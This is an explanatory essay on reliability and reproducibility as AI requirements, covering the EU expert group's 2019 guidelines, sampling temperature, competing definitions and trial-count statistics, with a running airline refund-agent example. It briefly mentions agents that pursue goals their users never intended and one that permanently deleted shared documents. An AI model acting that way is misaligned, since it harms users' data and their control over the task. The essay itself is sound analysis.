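# Reliability and reproducibility as requirements for AI systems

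## Where the requirement comes from

Public bodies and researchers ask that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be reliable and reproducible. A reliable system works as it should across a range of inputs and situations, and a reproducible one behaves the same way when someone repeats an experiment on it under the same conditions. In April 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission asked for both in its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The group wanted reproducibility because scientists and policymakers need it to describe accurately what AI systems do.

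Suppose an airline lets an AI agent decide refund requests. A passenger asks for her money back because the airline moved her flight by four hours. An inspector from the consumer regulator submits her message five times, with the same booking attached each time. The agent approves the refund three times and refuses it twice.

The regulator could report that the agent was wrong at least twice if the fare rules allow only one right answer. The two refusals were mistakes if the passenger is owed the money, and the three approvals were mistakes if she isn't. The regulator could also report that two passengers with identical claims may get different decisions, which many people would find unfair whatever the fare rules are.

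If the airline's agent approves three of five identical refund requests, the inspector can't say that it refunds passengers in this position or that it refuses them. She can estimate an approval rate, but five attempts are weak evidence for one. If she comes back a month later and sees five approvals, she can't tell whether the airline fixed something or she got a lucky streak, because an agent that still approves 60 percent of the time would produce five approvals in a row on about one visit in thirteen. Similarly, if a refused passenger complains and the airline runs her request again and gets an approval, the second result doesn't explain the first. The inspector also learns nothing from five copies of one message about how the agent treats a passenger who writes in Polish or whose booking covers two airlines.

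### The passage of April 2019

The expert group covered both requirements in one short paragraph headed "Reliability and Reproducibility". It wrote that a reliable AI system "works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations", and that people need this reliability to scrutinise a system and prevent unintended harms. It defined reproducibility as whether an AI experiment "exhibits the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions", which helps scientists and policymakers describe AI systems accurately.

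So the Polish-speaking passenger and the two-airline booking raise a question of reliability, and the five identical requests raise one of reproducibility.

The group ends the paragraph by saying that replication files can make it easier to test a system and reproduce its behaviour. In a footnote, it defines these as files that replicate each step of a system's development, from the research and first data collection through to the results. For the refund agent, someone would have to keep not just a log of the five decisions but also the model, the airline's instructions to it, the settings, and the booking data as they stood on the day.

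The paragraph belongs to a larger scheme. On its official page for the text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the Commission lists seven requirements that a system should meet before anyone calls it trustworthy:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
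- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Reliability and reproducibility fall under technical robustness and safety, together with resistance to attack, a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, and accuracy. The Commission justifies these requirements together as the only way to minimise and prevent unintentional harm.

### Who wrote it, and with what authority

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, as part of the AI strategy it had published in April. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Its 52 members came from 28 countries. They included academics in ethics, law and computer science, employees of companies such as Airbus, Google, IBM and SAP, and people from trade unions, consumer organisations such as BEUC,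 and the digital rights group Access Now. The group had nine months to write the guidelines, met nine times in person before adopting them, and also had a second report to write.

The rules of procedure called for consensus. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but nobody did. Smuha notes that the consensus covered the document as a whole and that not every member necessarily agrees with every statement in it, so the lack of dissent is weaker support for any one paragraph than it may seem. The fiercest arguments were about a separate issue, whether to list artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can) among the ethical risks, which the members were still debating in the last hour of their last meeting.

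The guidelines are not law. The Commission had explicitly asked for a non-binding text, and expert groups of this kind cannot make binding rules anyway. Some commenters on the draft suspected "ethics-washing", meaning the use of voluntary principles to prevent real regulation. The group answered by separating "lawful" from "ethical" in its description of trustworthy AI and restating that the guidelines were no substitute for legislation. In its second report, in June 2019, it went further and asked European institutions to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that can significantly affect people's lives.

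So no regulator could fine the airline for not following the 2019 paragraph. The group did, however, test its assessment list, a set of questions for developers, with outside organisations in the second half of 2019. It published a final version, with its own definitions, in July 2020. The Commission drew heavily on the group's work for a policy paper in February 2020 and later proposed a binding EU regulation, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *The European AI Alliance*.

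### What the draft had asked for

The High-Level Expert Group on AI had published an earlier version, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. The draft already had the heading "Reliability & Reproducibility" under robustness, which was then one of ten requirements, but the text below it differs from the later version and does not define reliability. The experts asked that independent evaluators be able to confirm and reproduce the accuracy of a system's results.

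They also acknowledged the obstacles. AI systems are complex, opaque, and sensitive to training conditions. Many are also non-deterministic, so their output can vary even when the input and settings stay the same. Elsewhere in the draft, the group concluded that traditional testing is not enough for such systems and listed "algorithmic repeatability" among a few areas that needed more research.

In its December draft, the group called reproducibility essential for results that are "consistent across different situations, computational frameworks and input data". By April, it had made consistency across situations and inputs the definition of reliability, and reproducibility meant only repetition under the same conditions. To check whether the agent is reproducible, the inspector at the airline would have to vary the messages under the December wording, but send the same message again under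 the April wording.

In the draft, the experts also warned that poor reproducibility can lead to unintended discrimination. Under "non-discrimination", they drafted questions asking developers about sources of "decision variability that occur in same execution conditions", and whether that variability affects fundamental rights. The refund case fits this almost exactly, because the same passenger got different decisions on the same message. The April paragraph doesn't link reproducibility to discrimination. It gives the prevention of harm as a reason for reliability, and presents reproducibility only as an aid to description. It also leaves out the mention of independent evaluators and the list of obstacles, and adds mentions of policymakers and replication files.

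The group's reasons for making these changes are unclear. The draft received more than 500 comments during six weeks of open consultation, and Smuha reports that several commenters wanted more emphasis on how far the ethical problems of AI depend on context. A definition of reliability that mentions "a range of situations" would fit that request, but the connection is a guess.

### How a language model produces an answer

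The group was writing about AI in general. One of the failures in its draft comes from image recognition, where a small change to the data can make a system confuse a school bus with an ostrich. Much of the later evidence on reliability and reproducibility concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and agents like the airline's. That evidence is hard to understand without a rough idea of how these models work.

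A language model produces text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position, and the process repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

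Because the draw is random, the same model can produce different answers from the same input even when nothing has malfunctioned. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small difference early on can grow. If one draft of the agent's reasoning begins with "The delay" and another with "The fare", they may end in different decisions.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If the model gives token *i* the score *s*ᵢ, and *T* is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

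*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the gaps between scores, so the favourite wins more often. Dividing by a large *T* squeezes them.

A simplified refund agent might decide by a single draw between "approve" and "refuse", with odds of 3 to 2 for approval, or 60 percent, at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares the odds to 9 to 4, and the agent approves 69 percent of the time. At 0.1, it raises the original odds to the tenth power, and the agent approves 98 percent of the time. At temperature 2, the approval rate drops to 55 percent.

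At temperature zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. In principle, our agent would then approve all five requests, though in practice some variation can remain even at zero. This consistency would not make the agent more correct. If the fare rules don't allow the request, an agent at temperature zero gives the passenger the wrong answer five times instead of three.

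### Prompts, runs and agents

The prompt is all the text that goes into a model. For the refund agent, it would include the airline's standing instructions, the booking record, perhaps today's date, and the conversation so far. "The same conditions" therefore requires more than the same customer message. If a passenger sends the same message on Monday and on Thursday, the model may receive two different prompts.

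A run is one complete attempt by a system at one task, so the inspector's test consisted of five runs of one task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark for refund agents might hold a hundred requests with known right answers, and the score would be the share that an agent decides correctly. If researchers run each task only once, two quite different agents can both score 80 percent. One might get the same 80 requests right every time and the same 20 wrong, while the other might get each of the hundred right four times in five. The airline could route the first agent's 20 bad cases to a human, if it knew which they were, but it couldn't tell which of the second agent's cases to route.

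An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only writes a reply. An agent handling an airline refund, for example, looks up the booking, searches the fare rules, may check whether the flight was actually rescheduled, and then calls the payment system. Each tool's output goes into the prompt for the next step. Two runs can therefore diverge at more points than with a chatbot, and the tools themselves can behave differently, as when a database times out in one run and answers in the next. As a rough illustration, if an agent takes ten independent steps and has a 95 percent chance of repeating its previous action at each one, it repeats the whole sequence only about 60 percent of the time.

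Reproducibility also depends on who holds the model. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine the scores that the model computes for any given text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so an inspector could keep a copy and run the same model five years later. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers can use it only through the provider's service. The provider can change or withdraw the model, and some providers don't let customers set the temperature. An airline that builds its refund agent on a hosted model can save its own instructions and logs but not the model, and it can't supply replication files for a development process that took place at another company.

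## What the two words mean and whether the argument holds

Metrologists, computer scientists and the expert group use "reproducible" to mean different things, so an airline and a regulator could agree about every run of the refund agent and still disagree about whether it is reproducible. "Reliable" causes less confusion, but its definitions also differ, and what a tester has to do depends on which one is used.

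The High-Level Expert Group on AI changed its wording within fifteen months. Its final questionnaire for developers, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* of July 2020, has a glossary with new entries for reliability and reproducibility. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1996 software handbook and a 2004 taxonomy for the older engineering sense of reliability. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) compares sixteen entries on reproducibility from the scientific literature and adds a new definition.

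*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) quotes two more sets of definitions. One is from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The other is from the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML, 2012).

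| Word | Source | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 2019 guidelines | The system works properly across a range of inputs and situations | It decides correctly in Polish as well as in English |
| Reliability | High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020 | The system behaves as expected, even on inputs that nobody used in training or testing | It copes with a kind of ticket that the airline introduced last week |
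| Reliability | Classical engineering, in Rabanser and colleagues | The probability that the system runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions | It has a 64 percent chance of getting 50 requests in a row right |
| Reproducibility | 2019 guidelines | An experiment gives the same behaviour when someone repeats it under the same conditions | The same message gets the same decision |
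| Reproducibility | High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020 | Two actions with the same input and method give close results | Decisions on one message nearly always agree |
| Repeatability | Metrology vocabulary | Measurements agree when procedure, operator, instrument, conditions and place stay the same and little time passes | One inspector measures the approval rate twice in an afternoon and gets similar figures |
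| Reproducibility | Metrology vocabulary | Measurements agree although places, operators and instruments differ | Regulators in two countries, each with their own test software, get similar figures |
| Reproducibility | US National Academies, 2019 | Repeating the computation gives the same results | A second analyst reruns the inspector's calculation on her data and gets her figure |
| Replicability | US National Academies, 2019 | Separate studies of the same question give consistent results | A new study with new messages finds a similar approval rate |
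| Reproducibility | ACM, since 2020 | A different team gets the result with the original team's materials | Another regulator runs the inspector's test software |
| Replicability | ACM, since 2020 | A different team gets the result with materials of its own | Another regulator writes its own test |
| Reproducibility | Gundersen | Independent investigators follow the original documentation and reach the same conclusion | Another regulator follows the inspector's notes and also concludes that the agent treats identical requests differently |

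### What counts as reliable

A system can "behave as expected" without "working properly". If the refund agent refuses every booking that covers two airlines, and the airline's staff have noticed the pattern, the agent is behaving as they expect. It still isn't working properly, because the airline owes some of those passengers money. The expert group presumably meant "as it should" in both documents, but a developer could use the 2020 wording to defend a known fault.

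In 2020 the group also made its requirement for inputs stricter, asking that a system cope with novel ones. Nobody can check this directly, because an input is no longer untested once someone tests it. Testers have to infer how the system will handle other inputs from the ones they tried, and the inference is less reliable the less those inputs resemble each other.

In classical engineering, reliability is a number. To calculate it, engineers must define what counts as a failure and specify the operating conditions under which the number holds. They also need an operational profile, which is a record or forecast of how often each kind of demand occurs.

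The operational profile matters more than one might think. Say the agent decides wrongly on a share *f*ₖ of requests of kind *k*, and such requests make up a share *q*ₖ of the traffic. Its overall error rate is

*p* = Σₖ *q*ₖ *f*ₖ

and, if errors are independent of one another, the probability that it gets through *n* requests without a mistake is

*R* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an agent gets 0.5 percent of ordinary bookings and 20 percent of two-airline bookings wrong. In a normal week, when 2 percent of requests involve two airlines, it gets 0.89 percent of all requests wrong and has a 64 percent chance of handling 50 in a row correctly. In a holiday week, when the share of two-airline requests rises to 30 percent, the same agent, unchanged, gets 6.35 percent of requests wrong, and its chance of handling 50 in a row correctly drops to about 4 percent.

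So a reliability figure describes a system together with how it is used. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, guidance from an EU-funded project on ethics and law in information technology, advises developers to write down the conditions they designed a system for, because its use can gradually drift from what they intended.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet apply the classical definition to AI agents. Failure is ambiguous because an agent may reach the right result unsafely, for instance by paying a correct refund without checking who is asking. The demands are open-ended because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed. Operating conditions also change with the surrounding software, data and users. The researchers therefore offer measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as a working substitute, and expect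 the field to formally define failures and operating conditions later.

Their doubts seem weaker for a narrow agent than for a general assistant. The airline's fare rules define most failures, and its booking records show which requests arrive and how often. It could limit its reliability claim to a stated range, such as economy tickets on one airline in two languages. This would keep the breadth that the expert group wanted and add the boundary that engineers insist on.

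### Why the 2019 "reproducibility" is repeatability

Metrologists would call the expert group's "reproducibility" repeatability. They define repeatability as agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility as agreement under different conditions. Belz and colleagues translate metrological repeatability as "reproducibility under same conditions", which is very close to the group's 2019 wording. A laboratory manager who read the guidelines using the metrological definitions would expect regulators in several countries to get the same figure with different equipment, which the group did not ask for.

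Metrologists also name the case in between, calling it "intermediate precision". AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* explains that measurements under these conditions share a procedure and a place but are made over a long period, during which operators, calibrations and instruments may change. This fits the inspector who returns to the airline's website after a month and sends the same message, perhaps to a different model.

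The vocabulary also applies "repeatability" and "reproducibility" only to measurements, never to systems or findings, and AI researchers could do the same. They would then have to say what they are measuring, such as the share of approvals in a hundred runs of one message. Both properties are also matters of degree. Laboratories usually express precision as a number, such as a standard deviation, according to the International Association of Geoanalysts, whose field is the chemical analysis of rocks. The expert group moved in this direction in 2020, when it replaced "the same behaviour" with "closeness" between results. The vocabulary's wording may change, since a draft of a new edition appeared in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026).

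Computer scientists have caused some of the confusion. Until August 2020, the ACM used "replicability" for getting a result with the original team's materials and "reproducibility" for getting it without them. It then swapped the definitions, after a standards body asked it to match usage in the rest of science. Readers who find either word in an older computing paper need to check the date to know which definition applies.

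In *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) sorted the competing terms and recommended a usage close to the ACM's current one. A researcher tests repeatability by repeating her own experiment. An independent researcher tests reproducibility by using the original data and set-up, and replicability by using new data or a different set-up. Albertoni and colleagues chose among existing terms because new ones would have added to the confusion.

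The expert group didn't say in 2019 who should do the repeating. This hardly matters for an automated test. Gundersen, whose definition requires independent investigators, concedes that when other investigators run the same program on the same hardware, the only difference is who starts it.

What the original team shares matters much more, and Gundersen uses it to sort reproducibility studies into four types. The second team may have only a written description (R1), the description and the code (R2), the description and the data (R3), or all three (R4). The replication files of the 2019 guidelines are meant for R4 studies. In an R1 study, the second team has to rebuild everything, which is harder and fails more often, but a success shows that the finding doesn't depend on one piece of code or one dataset.

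### How much sameness is enough

"The same behaviour" can mean three things for the refund agent. Identical output means it writes exactly the same letter every time. The same outcome means the wording may vary but the decision doesn't. The same rate means individual decisions vary too, and only the share of approvals over many runs stays the same.

Identical output guarantees the same outcome, as long as the same letter always triggers the same payment. The same outcome guarantees the same rate, which is then either 0 or 100 percent. However, different outputs can lead to the same outcome, and the rate can stay the same while individual outcomes vary.

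A system that uses chance can produce a given result at a steady rate without ever writing the same text twice. The weights, the prompt and the temperature together fix how probable each answer is, and drawing an answer doesn't change those probabilities. If an agent approves a request with probability 0.6, two runs reach the same decision with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and five runs all agree only about 9 percent of the time. But over a thousand runs today and another thousand tomorrow, both approval rates will usually be within about three percentage points of 60 percent.

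Identical letters are even rarer. If two runs have a 99 percent chance of choosing the same next token whenever their texts have matched so far, they produce the same 200-token letter about 13 percent of the time.

The two shares of approvals will almost never match exactly, so "the same rate" needs a tolerance. The ACM's reviewers of published research likewise accept a result that agrees with the original within a margin suited to the type of experiment, provided the main claims still hold despite the difference.

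Gundersen draws similar distinctions with different labels, one of which is easy to misread. He uses "outcome" to mean the raw output, so his "outcome reproducible" corresponds to identical output here. His later essay for the OECD, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, illustrates the degrees with a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The experiment is outcome reproducible if every picture gets the same label again. It is analysis reproducible if some labels change but the same statistical test still shows that one algorithm beats another. It is reproducible in its interpretation if a different test leads to that conclusion. The inspector who gets 61 percent on one day and 59 percent on the next has an analysis-reproducible result.

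Different people need different degrees of consistency from a system. An engineer investigating why one passenger got a refusal wants identical output so that she can reproduce the fault. The passenger cares about the outcome, and a steady rate of 60 percent doesn't help someone in the other 40 percent. A regulator who wants to publish a statement about the airline needs only the rate.

### Reliable, reproducible, both or neither

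An airline could build a system that is both reliable and reproducible by removing randomness from the decision. Passengers would enter their flight and the reason for their claim in a form, ordinary software would apply the fare rules, and the language model would only write the letter. If the rules are complete and correctly programmed, every passenger in the stated range would get the right decision, and would get the same one if they asked again, though the wording of the letter might vary.

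A reproducible system can be unreliable. An agent might read dates in the American order and take a flight on 3 April, written 3/4, to be on 4 March. It would then find no schedule change for 4 March and refuse the refund. The inspector would get the same refusal every time they sent the message. A passenger who flies on 20 April would get a correct decision, because there is no twentieth month and the agent falls back on the European order.

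An error that a system repeats consistently can look like reliability. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that rerunning the same code on the same data will probably give the same result, but that result may be wrong because of an error or bias in the code or data. Metrologists distinguish precision from accuracy for this reason. In its 2020 glossary, the High-Level Expert Group on AI defines AI bias as "systematic and repeatable errors" that lead to unfair outcomes. The group had warned in the December 2018 draft that poor reproducibility can produce discrimination, but its later definition implies that discrimination can also persist because a system's results are reproducible.

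Errors that repeat still have an advantage over random ones. Once someone has tried a few dates, she can describe the fault in a sentence and an engineer can fix it in an afternoon. Rabanser and colleagues, who also use an airline's refund agent as an example, consider an agent with a fixed set of failures far more manageable than one that fails at random.

A system can be reliable without being reproducible if its task has several right answers. For example, an agent asked to rebook a stranded passenger may choose a different one of three equally good flights on each run. But if the task is a yes-or-no decision, a reliable agent will almost always repeat its outcomes. An agent that decides correctly with probability 0.99 gives the same decision on two runs with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98 percent.

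Reproducibility may not follow automatically as systems improve. Rabanser and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that reliability will follow from capability. They agree that a system with perfect accuracy is trivially consistent. But this holds only at perfect accuracy, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks on which no system scores 100 percent.

The agent that approved three of five identical requests is neither reliable nor reproducible in its outcomes. If its approval rate stays at 60 percent for months, its rate is reproducible, which makes it reproducible but unreliable, like the agent that misreads dates. If the provider then replaces the model and the rate jumps to 85 percent, the rate is no longer reproducible either. The word "reproducible" therefore tells a regulator little unless someone specifies whether it refers to each outcome or only to the overall rate.

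### The argument, step by step

The expert group's case for the two requirements can be written out as follows:

1. If an experiment on a system gives the same behaviour when someone repeats it, scientists and policymakers can describe the system accurately.
2. If they can describe it accurately, they can scrutinise it.
3. If the system works properly across a range of inputs and situations, it doesn't cause unintended harm.
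4. Society needs both scrutiny and protection from such harm.
5. So AI systems should be reproducible and reliable.

According to steps 1 to 3, a property is enough for some benefit. That doesn't make it a requirement, because there may be other ways to get the same benefit. But the group also said that people *need* reliability for scrutiny and prevention, and the European Commission called the technical requirements, taken together, the only way to prevent unintentional harm. So each step holds only if the property is enough for the benefit and the benefit is impossible without it.

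Repeated behaviour permits accurate description, but only of what the tester repeated. If the agent refuses a Polish message twenty times, the inspector can write that it refuses this message, but not that it disadvantages Polish speakers. Gundersen distinguishes reproducing a result from corroborating a hypothesis. Repeating an experiment makes people surer of its result, but only new and different experiments support the hypothesis behind it. To test for a disadvantage to Polish speakers, the inspector would need other Polish messages, each paired with an English message that makes the same claim.

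Strict repetition isn't necessary for description either. Physicists can't predict when a single radioactive atom will decay, but they can describe radioactive materials very accurately by their half-lives. "This agent approves about 60 percent of such requests" is the same kind of description. The rate has to be stable, or the description will quickly go out of date, and the conditions have to be recorded so that a second inspector knows what to hold fixed. The first step of the argument holds if "the same behaviour" means the same rate, but it is too strict if it means identical output.

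To scrutinise the agent, the inspector has to compare its behaviour with a standard, so she needs the fare rules as well as a description. She also needs enough access to the system to run her tests. If she has the rules and the access, an accurate description gives her most of what else she needs.

In the 2019 text, though, the group tied scrutiny to reliability, which seems to be a mistake. People often scrutinise unreliable systems, for example when they investigate accidents. If scrutiny depended on reliability, regulators could examine only the systems that least needed it. Scrutiny depends much more on reproducibility. If an inspector and an airline get different decisions on the same request, they can't settle who is mistaken unless both know how much the agent varies.

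Read more charitably, the argument is that a developer who claims a system is reliable has to state the range over which it is reliable, which gives outsiders something to test. The claim then helps scrutiny even if it turns out to be false.

Logging is an alternative to reproducibility here too. In 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked developers whether they could trace which data and which model or rules led to a given decision, and whether they kept adequate logs. If the log shows that the agent looked up the wrong flight, the inspector knows why the passenger was refused without having to run the agent again. But the log explains only that one case, and she needs repeated runs to learn how often the error happens.

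The third step of the argument is the weakest. "Properly" means as the designers intended, so an agent that applies an unfair fare rule without error will consistently harm passengers. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue a goal its user never intended.

Success rates also don't measure how bad the failures are. The same researchers describe two file-management agents that each complete 80 percent of their tasks. One fails by misnaming a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, so any company would prefer the first.

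Reliability can even add to harm by changing how people behave. A clerk who has seen the agent get 500 cases right may not read the next one. The 2020 questionnaire includes a question about such over-reliance. Rabanser and colleagues worry that good reliability scores could become an excuse to deploy a system too early.

There are other protections besides breadth. The airline could let the agent handle simple bookings and send all others to a human. Rabanser and colleagues think that AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers check their suggestions before using them. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The expert group itself asked for fallback plans in the same part of the guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea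 that a system must work everywhere.

The group later linked reproducibility to harm more directly than the argument does. In the 2020 questionnaire, it asked whether a system could cause damage "in case of low reliability and/or reproducibility". This question restores part of what the group had cut between the draft and the final guidelines. It also makes the case stronger, because treating identical passengers unequally is itself a harm, whether or not it makes the system harder to describe and scrutinize.

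With these repairs, the argument supports requiring stable rates under recorded conditions, and correct operation within a stated range with a fallback outside it. It doesn't support requiring identical output from every system, or show that a reliable and reproducible system is safe.

### Is exact repetition worth the trouble?

The computer scientist Chris Drummond titled a 2009 workshop paper "Replicability is not reproducibility: nor is it good science". Gundersen quotes him as saying that "reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", so what the expert group calls reproducibility is what Drummond calls replicability. Drummond objects that exact repetition adds little to knowledge. Gundersen largely agrees, and sees little if any value in having a second person run the same program on the same machine.

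The objection is partly right. If the agent misreads dates in the same way every time, running one message more than a few times adds nothing. A regulator with money for a thousand runs should therefore not use them all on one passenger.

But Drummond was writing about science, where the program is usually only a means of learning about the world, whereas the inspector wants to know about the program itself. If it uses chance, each repetition gives her a new observation of it, and she can't estimate its approval rate any other way. Repetition can also reveal unexpected differences in software that ought to give the same result every time. Gundersen lists hardware, operating systems, compiler settings and the numbers that start random processes among the causes of different outcomes.

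Exact repetition also helps show the effect of a change. If the inspector translates a message into Polish and the approval turns into a refusal, the language may be the reason, or the agent may have refused the English version on a second try. She has to know how much the agent's answers vary when the message stays the same before she can attribute the refusal to the translation. Gundersen argues for sharing complete documentation for a similar reason. With all the code and data, investigators can replace one part of an experiment at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds.

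### One standard for every field?

The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli argued in 2018 that no single standard of reproducibility suits all research. Gundersen points out in his OECD essay that a computational experiment can produce identical output twice because some computations are deterministic, while experiments with people or living material almost never do. Someone who fills in a survey twice, for example, is unlikely to give all the same answers.

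AI research includes work on both sides of this distinction, and the 2019 guidelines cover both in one sentence. The inspector is doing a computational experiment when she sends recorded messages to a copy of the agent. The airline's trial with 2,000 real passengers is closer to a survey, and nobody can repeat it under exactly the same conditions because passengers get annoyed and change their minds.

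Gundersen thinks that a good definition should work in every discipline. He and Leonelli can both be right if a definition isn't the same thing as a standard. His definition requires only that independent researchers reach the same conclusion, and his degrees of reproducibility allow for a field in which raw results never match. The objection then applies to anyone who takes "the same behaviour" to mean identical output in every case. The requirement still holds if researchers state, for each study, which kind of sameness they are aiming for and how large a difference they will accept.

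An airline with this freedom could look at its results first and then pick a standard they meet, so it would have to commit to one before the test.

### When variation is the point

For some uses, repetition is a defect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time, which would score high on consistency but be useless. They contrast it with an agent that writes code in an automated build process, where users expect identical inputs to give identical outputs. An agent that always takes the same steps is easier to audit, but one that tries different steps may get around an obstacle. The researchers say users should weight each measure according to the job and leave out those that work against it.

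That reply is sensible, but it concedes more than it needs to. People who use a brainstorming tool want different ideas each time, but they also want it to work as well one day as the next. A publisher who uses it for advertising slogans will want the share of defamatory ones to stay consistently very low. The output can vary while the rate of acceptable output stays stable, and that stable rate is what an accurate description of the tool requires.

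A developer can sometimes get both variety and exact repetition. The "random" draws in most software come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. A tool that writes slogans can use a new seed for every request and store it with the prompt and settings. The user then gets new slogans each morning, and an investigator with the same model, software and hardware has a good chance of regenerating the one that caused a complaint. With a hosted model, this works only if the provider lets customers set the seed and keeps the old model available.

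## How many trials a reliability claim needs

An inspector who wants to publish an approval rate has to choose how many different requests to send and how many times to repeat each one. Repeats show how much the agent varies on the same request, and new requests show how much requests differ in difficulty, but a single success rate mixes these two kinds of variation.

### Two agents that score 60 percent

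Two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways. For example, on a benchmark of ten refund requests, agent A always decides the same six correctly and the other four wrongly, while agent B decides each request correctly with probability 0.6. Both score 60 percent on average.

Count a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a random request and a random run, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both agents. If *x* is an agent's probability of success on a given task, a standard result called the law of total variance splits this into two parts:

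total variance = Var(*x*) + E[*x*(1 − *x*)]

The first part is the variance between tasks and the second is the average variance within a task. For agent A, *x* is 1 on six tasks and 0 on four, so the between-task part is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24, and the within-task part is zero. For agent B, *x* is 0.6 on every task, so all 0.24 is within-task variance.

Telling the agents apart takes at least two runs per request, and two are usually enough. Agent A makes the same ten decisions both times. Agent B's two runs agree on any one request with probability 0.52, and on all ten only about once in 700 tries.

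With more runs, the inspector can ask how often an agent succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. Programmers already used the first measure, pass@*k*, for AI-written code, because automatic tests can pick out the one attempt in *k* that works. A passenger gets a single attempt and has no such tests. For this reason Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customers, proposed pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For one task with a success probability of 0.6 and five runs,

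pass@5 = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.990

pass^5 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

The second figure is the same as an inspector's one-in-thirteen chance of seeing five approvals in a row, which could mislead the inspector. As *k* grows, pass^*k* approaches the share of tasks that an agent never gets wrong, which is 60 percent for agent A and zero for agent B.

Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. One of the agents used Devstral 2, an open-weight model.

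| Agent | One run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |
| Devstral 2, in Bjarnason and colleagues | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The Devstral agent would have solved only about 10 percent of the 500 tasks in all five runs if every task had been equally hard for it, so it is closer to agent A. But the gap between the last two columns means that, over five runs, the agent would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on about 27 percent of the tasks.

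Yao and colleagues estimate pass^*k* from a small number of runs by taking every possible set of *k* runs and finding the share in which all *k* are successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, which gives 0.22. Raising the success rate to the fifth power gives 0.8⁵ = 0.33, but this method gives too high a figure on average. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents, also reports pass^*k*, alongside pass@*k*.

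### Trials without a failure

Suppose the airline improves its agent and the inspector finds no mistakes. The failure rate may still be above zero, so she needs to know how high it could plausibly be.

For an error rate *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as before. The conventional 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

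(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 percent, and a bound of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials. The approximation is poor for very few trials: after five without a failure, it gives 60 percent, while the exact equation gives 45 percent, which is still a very weak claim.

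An agent needs to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing such a test. One that fails once in a thousand requests on average has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in ten thousand has about a 74 percent chance. If the agent fails once during the test, the inspector needs about 4,700 trials in total to claim the same bound. She also has to fix the number of trials in advance, since a tester who keeps going until the record looks good can get almost any result.

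Three thousand trials are practical for a refund agent, because a computer can run many requests at once. But in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a system meets this target would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

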